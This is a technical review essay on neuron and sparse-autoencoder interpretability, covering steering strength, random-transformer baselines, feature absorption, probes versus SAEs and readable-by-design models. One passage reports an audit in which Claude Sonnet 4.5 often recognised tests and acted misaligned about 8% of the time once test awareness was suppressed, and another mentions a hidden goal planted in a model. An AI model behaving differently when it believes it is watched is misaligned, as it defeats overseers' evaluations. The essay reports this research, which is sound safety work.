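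If features were packed arbitrarily, separately trained models should have different overlapping pairs, so the recurrence of the same pairs is some evidence against arbitrary packing. Gong and colleagues used two language models to look for less obvious relations in 459,229 pairs that overlapped in both small models, and at least one identified a plausible relation in 27.7% of them. Both missed a possible relation between Beethoven and frustration, which the researchers suggest texts may mention together because of the composer's deafness. In a separate test, a language model compared overlapping pairs with pairs that overlapped less but had equally similar descriptions. It picked the overlapping pair as more related 64.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the "unrelated" features are therefore probably related in ways that their short descriptions leave out.

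### The strength of the push

The formula describes readings only in the layer where the push takes place. Later layers respond to these readings nonlinearly, so doubling the push may not double the effect. Suppose one neuron becomes active when the reading along *u* exceeds 1, and another becomes active above 3 and cancels the first. If the reading starts at 0, a push of 2 activates only the first neuron, but a push of 4 in the same direction activates both, so their effects cancel.

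*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a single vector was trained to steer a language model toward a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment, so the label "negative sentiment" would describe the vector at only one strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

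Hewitt found these vectors by optimising them for this purpose, so they don't show that most directions behave this way. He expects the objection that such vectors are unnatural, and replies that nobody has a good definition of a natural one. His examples still show that a steering result at one strength may not hold at another.

Strongly amplifying a neuron can also make it look more important than it normally is. In the small models, Gong and colleagues found a few neurons connected to more than 500 groups of features. Amplifying these neurons changed the output greatly, but removing them had less effect than removing neurons with fewer connections.

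The website *Neuron Persona Library* gives the results of pushing every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B, one at a time and in both directions, and asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus." Each push was between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the stream vector, so many pushes were longer than the vector they were added to. Under strong pushes, processing the same prompt in a different batch changed about a third of the replies. The experiment shows that one neuron's output vector can redirect a whole reply, but not that neuron 271 has anything to do with smallpox in ordinary use.

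### Choosing a neuron by reading it

If readings are accurate, people should be able to use them to pick neurons or directions that steer a model as intended. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for steering models toward a concept and for detecting the concept, found that even simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoder features.

Part of the problem may have been the choice of features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label features that steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices. This result partly rebuts *AxBench*, although it relies on supervision to find the right features. But features chosen using only the interpretability-based parts of the procedure also had surprisingly strong effects that matched their labels.

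Shone and Dunlap tried the same with neurons in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens lists, without extra training or labelled examples. These neurons' output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did. This is stronger evidence for the readings than a trained vector's success would be, because nobody had adjusted the output vectors to pass the test. An optimised direction may work because the optimiser found an unused pathway, as in the patching example.

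The neurons were less successful as detectors. They generally recognised harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can combine many activations to cancel interference, while a single neuron's activation includes whatever interference reaches it. A neuron can therefore have a useful output even if its activation is an imperfect detector.

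### What an effect adds to a readable list

Changing a feature's activation can show which of several similar-looking features affects a model's output. In a May 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five learned features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt when they multiplied its activation by a negative number. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all promoted tokens that seemed related to blue, but the texts that activated one of them were not specifically about blue. The promoted tokens alone would not have shown which feature mattered for the answer.

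An effect on one prompt is consistent with several labels for a neuron. If removing a neuron makes "John" less likely after a question about the fourth Gospel, the neuron might promote the name, Gospel writers or biblical figures in general. A prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper helps to distinguish these labels, because removing the neuron should make "John" less likely there only if the neuron promotes the name itself. The label should also predict what stays the same, such as the probability of "Mary" in a sentence about shopping. Researchers can repeat the test with random directions of the same length to check whether any change of that size has the same effect. To learn what the neuron does in ordinary text, they have to keep its activation within its normal range.

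## Do learned features or specially trained models read better?

Researchers most often deal with unreadable neurons by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find more readable directions in an existing model. Others train the language model itself so that its parts are easier to read, or split a finished model's neurons into pieces that add up to the original.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

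A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to describe a layer's activation vectors as sums of a few feature directions. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present in a vector *x*:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here *eᵢ* is the vector of encoder weights for feature i, *cᵢ* is a bias, and *b* is a constant vector. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the strengths and the feature directions *dᵢ*:

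x′ = b + f₁ d₁ + f₂ d₂ + …

Training minimises

|x − x′|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight. Many newer SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest strengths for each token.

To see why a larger dictionary helps, suppose that legal text activates one neuron, HTTP requests activate another, and Korean activates both. An SAE with three entries can separate them:

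| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Legal entry | HTTP entry | Korean entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTTP request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The Korean entry has the direction (0.71, 0.71), so a strength of 1.41 rebuilds (1, 1). If the dictionary had only one entry for each neuron, Korean would need both entries at a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ instead of 1.41λ. The lower penalty pushes training toward giving Korean its own entry. But if a token were part of both legal text and an HTTP request, the SAE would activate the Korean entry. Like superposition, the method relies on features rarely occurring together.

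The encoder can compute the legal entry as ReLU(neuron 1 − neuron 2). The entry's encoder direction is then (1, −1), while its decoder direction is (1, 0). These differ in the same way as a probe's filter and its pattern. An entry's top-activating examples therefore come from its encoder vector, and its promoted tokens from its decoder vector.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model with 512 neurons. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and the researchers mainly studied one with 4,096. The median learned feature scored 12 out of 14 in the blind ratings, compared with 0 for the median neuron. They also looked for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working, like test loss for a language model, but didn't find one that satisfied them.

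### Readable features in random transformers

If an SAE's features are readable because they reveal what a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing shouldn't have them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

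- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding.

Each SAE had 64 times as many entries as the stream and kept 32 active per token. The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to generate an explanation of each. They then gave the same model passages with highlighted tokens and used it to classify, from the explanation, whether the highlights were correct. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correct highlight above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

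In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

The control suggests that the readability comes from the input tokens. A random transformer still gives each token the same starting vector, and an SAE can detect that vector after it has passed through random layers. "The word *bank*" is then an accurate explanation of the feature, but it describes the input rather than anything the model has computed. Dictionary size may explain why larger models gave closer scores. The SAE for the smallest model had 32,768 entries, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, while the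 largest had 262,144, or about five per token.

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their features stayed close to single tokens.

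The researchers suggest two possible mechanisms. Text may already consist of many rare features that a random network preserves, or the network may make its activations sparser by itself. They built toy models to show that both mechanisms are plausible, but they don't determine which one is correct.

The result shows that a high average score can't establish that training produced a model's features, though those features may still be meaningful. Ye and colleagues' scores for untrained neurons couldn't establish this either. Showing that training produced the features requires evidence of something a random model lacks, such as features that respond to many different words for the same thing, or that change the model's answers in the way their descriptions predict.

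### Split and absorbed features

An SAE's features also depend on the size of its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger one, which they call feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and their 4,096-entry dictionary had three. Each of the three is readable, but there is no obvious dictionary size at which the splitting should stop, so it is unclear what counts as one feature.

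Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter. Some features seemed to mean "starts with S" but stayed inactive on particular words, such as "short", because a separate feature for "short" carried the information about its first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and the word "short" contains both at a strength of 1. Two separate entries would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points halfway between them needs a strength of only 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. Korean got its own entry in the earlier example because of the same reduction. The penalty favors a single entry both when one real feature activates two neurons and when two real features often occur together.

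A list of the feature's top-activating examples would not show the gap, because every word on it would start with S. Someone using the feature as a detector would find the gap only by testing words that should activate it. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the random numbers at the start of training. *DUNE* compares SAEs trained on the image model DINOv2 with identical data but different starting points, pairing up their directions as well as possible. The average cosine between paired directions was 0.81 for SAEs with a fixed number of active features, 0.51 for a type that learns broad and narrow features together, and 0.13 for the original type with a penalty. A feature that disappears when someone retrains the SAE is poor evidence about the model, even if the feature is easy to read.

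### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and the missing part can matter a lot. Researchers test this by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the model runs. They often report "loss recovered". Setting the activations to zero increases the model's loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase that the reconstruction avoids.

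This measure can make a poor reconstruction look excellent. Suppose the model's loss is 2.2, rises to 12.2 when the activations are set to zero, and is 2.45 when the reconstruction replaces them. The SAE has recovered 97.5% of the loss. But language models improve slowly with more training, so the remaining gap can be large in terms of computing power. If loss can't fall below 1.7, and the part above 1.7 shrinks with training compute raised to the power −0.15, a model with a loss of 2.45 takes about a fifteenth of the compute to train as one with a loss of 2.2.

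*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) made this conversion for the best SAEs of the time. With an SAE inserted into its residual stream, a model typically performed about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit from layer to layer requires several SAEs at once, which may degrade the model further. In reply, Leo Gao agreed that loss recovered gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also accepted the basic point, but he noted that the right conversion is hard to find and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

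We can't tell from the size of the error what is missing. It could be thousands of features too rare to be included in the dictionary, or structure that doesn't fit the form of a sparse sum. Cammarata's related objection to the whole approach is that researchers end up studying an approximation of the network instead of the network itself.

### Losing to simple probes

SAEs can still be useful if their features help with practical tasks, and in 2025 several groups compared them with simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes built on SAE features on 113 classification datasets. The tests included conditions where readable features ought to help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets but had no consistent advantage.

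Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on types of data it hadn't seen. Probes that used a few SAE features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. The team had expected a classifier made of a few readable features to be more robust. Absorption may be part of the reason it wasn't, since a feature with unnoticed gaps will miss cases absent from the training data. An ordinary probe can also use information that the SAE leaves out.

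*AxBench* had similarly found that simple methods steered models better than SAE features, although later work narrowed the gap by choosing features more carefully.

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests evaluate them on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that most negative results concern concepts the researchers had already named. A probe needs someone to choose the concept and label examples, whereas an SAE can find concepts nobody was looking for. This is a persuasive case for using SAEs for discovery, but the discoveries still need testing, because SAEs also find readable features in random models.

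The DeepMind team largely agrees. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues credit SAEs with helping to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with exposing a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. For anyone who already knows what to look for, they recommend building a labelled dataset instead. They had given SAEs lower priority because the benefits didn't seem to justify the field's effort on them. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

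In their December 2025 post, the team said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward problems where progress can be measured. They regret spending much of 2024 on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, because nobody knew what a given error meant for any practical use. One of their examples is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it behaved in misaligned ways about 8% of the time after Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness. SAE features did no better than this simple vector.

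Some readers objected that important science rarely starts with a practical use in mind. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and they don't claim that full reverse-engineering is impossible. So their change of course reflects a judgment about which research is most useful, and it doesn't settle how readable SAE features are.

### Training models to be readable

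One could also train a model to have readable neurons from the start. Bricken and colleagues first tried forcing neurons to be inactive most of the time, in the extreme case allowing only one to be active at once. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and a different token follows each. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for either A or B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training pushes the neuron toward the second, polysemantic option because its loss is lower. The same pressure doesn't apply to SAEs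 because they learn to reconstruct activations instead of predicting tokens.

Softmax linear units, or SoLU, apply a gentler pressure. Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced them in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They replace the usual nonlinearity with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1. With four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) give the first neuron an activation of about 3.8. The inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) give each neuron only 0.25. A feature therefore has more effect if it is concentrated in one neuron than if it is spread over several.

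In blind ratings, the share of neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning rose from about 35% to about 60%. The models became worse at prediction at first, but an extra rescaling step after the nonlinearity restored nearly all of the lost performance. That step can also amplify small activations. The researchers suspected that the models were using this to pass other features through in superposition, which would make those features even harder to find. The share of readable neurons may therefore have risen partly because the models moved unreadable features into these small activations.

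In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections rather than the activations. They trained small models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places.

To find the circuit for a simple task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while it still did the task well. At the same overall prediction quality, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model's circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark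 and the second to copy its type. A person can follow every step, which isn't true of the 200-neuron verb circuit in Llama-3.1-8B.

A weight-sparse model needs about 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of equal ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also chose simple tasks by hand. Such models can show what readable computation looks like, but a circuit in one of them isn't evidence that a large commercial model solves the same task in the same way. To address this, the researchers tried linking sparse models to existing ones and reported early results.

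### Splitting neurons into subunits

*DUNE* (2026) takes an existing model and splits each neuron into subunits whose sum is exactly the original value:

1. Collect the inputs on which the neuron is most active.
2. For each one, multiply the activations in the previous layer by the neuron's incoming weights, which gives each earlier unit's contribution.
3. Group inputs with similar contributions. The clustering algorithm decides how many groups there are and can leave unclear cases out.
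4. Give each group a subunit. An incoming weight goes to the subunits whose group depends on it most, or is shared equally if no group stands out.

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 2, 3 and 1. The first is from a unit active on legal text, the second from a unit active on Korean, and the third from a unit active on both. The method splits the neuron into a legal subunit with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a Korean subunit with weights (0, 3, 0.5). On legal text, where the earlier activations are (1, 0, 1), the neuron's value is 3. The subunits' values, 2.5 and 0.5, add up to 3, but the Korean subunit is slightly active on legal text. Weak activations like this are common because the method doesn't set them to zero.

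In DINOv2, the split raised a similarity score for the top-activating images from 36 to 65, above the score of any SAE tested. Splitting the weights at random did much worse, so the gain doesn't come simply from having more units.

The results for language models are less clear. The researchers tested layers in two small models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. They split the coordinates of the MLP's output to the residual stream, not its hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues found that these coordinates are much worse units than neurons, so the method started with unusually mixed units. It split one coordinate, which responded to both web styling and conversational prose, into 24 subunits. The subunits that the researchers examined had narrower themes.

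In one Gemma layer, some SAEs did better than the subunits on three of four automated measures. The subunits did best on the fourth, which tests whether a description predicts the strength of activations, but they scored only 8.3, where perfect prediction scores 100. The subunits did much better when the tests ignored weak activations. With a cutoff at 25% of each unit's maximum, a language model's predictions of when the subunits would be active scored 85.5, the highest of any method at that cutoff.

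Like this method, ROTATE looks for readable parts of a neuron, but it searches for directions that promote a few tokens instead of following the neuron's inputs.

### Readability, faithfulness and cost

| Approach | Readability | Faithfulness to the original computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Far above neurons in a one-layer model, but random transformers can score similarly | Approximate, with a loss that can equal most of the training compute | A new dictionary for each layer, plus descriptions of its features |
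| SoLU | About 60% of neurons seem clear, up from 35% | Nothing to approximate, but some features may be better hidden | Training a new model |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Very high for simple tasks | Nothing to approximate, but it is a different model | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| *DUNE* | Above the original units in image models, mixed against SAEs in language models | Exact sum | About 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor for a layer of DINOv2 |

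The exact sums in the last row guarantee only that nothing is missing. Any way of dividing up the weights preserves the sum, including the random splits that were hard to read, so exactness doesn't show that the pieces correspond to separate steps in the model's computation. An SAE's features may correspond to such steps but leave out a good part of the computation.

The comparison also needs to include the neurons themselves, which nobody had much reason to include in 2023. They need no extra training and leave nothing out. Arora and colleagues used a better method of selecting neurons and built circuits from them that were about as small as circuits of SAE features. An SAE now has to provide something that neurons don't, such as a single unit for a phrase like "social security", which a model spreads over several neurons.

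### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, where much of the work on SAEs began, has also moved away from trying to take models apart completely. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be to break models down into readable components and describe how they interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that the company has to investigate real incidents, which often means working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

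These reasons concern urgency and don't imply that SAEs have failed. Anthropic researchers were still developing a new type in June (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). But some of the team's newer tools need no learned dictionary. One is the J++ lens, an improvement on the J-lens presented in October (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, and it reveals unstated intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens does. But its readings are still lists of tokens, so they may not be useful for a feature such as the first digit of a page range, which an SAE can find.
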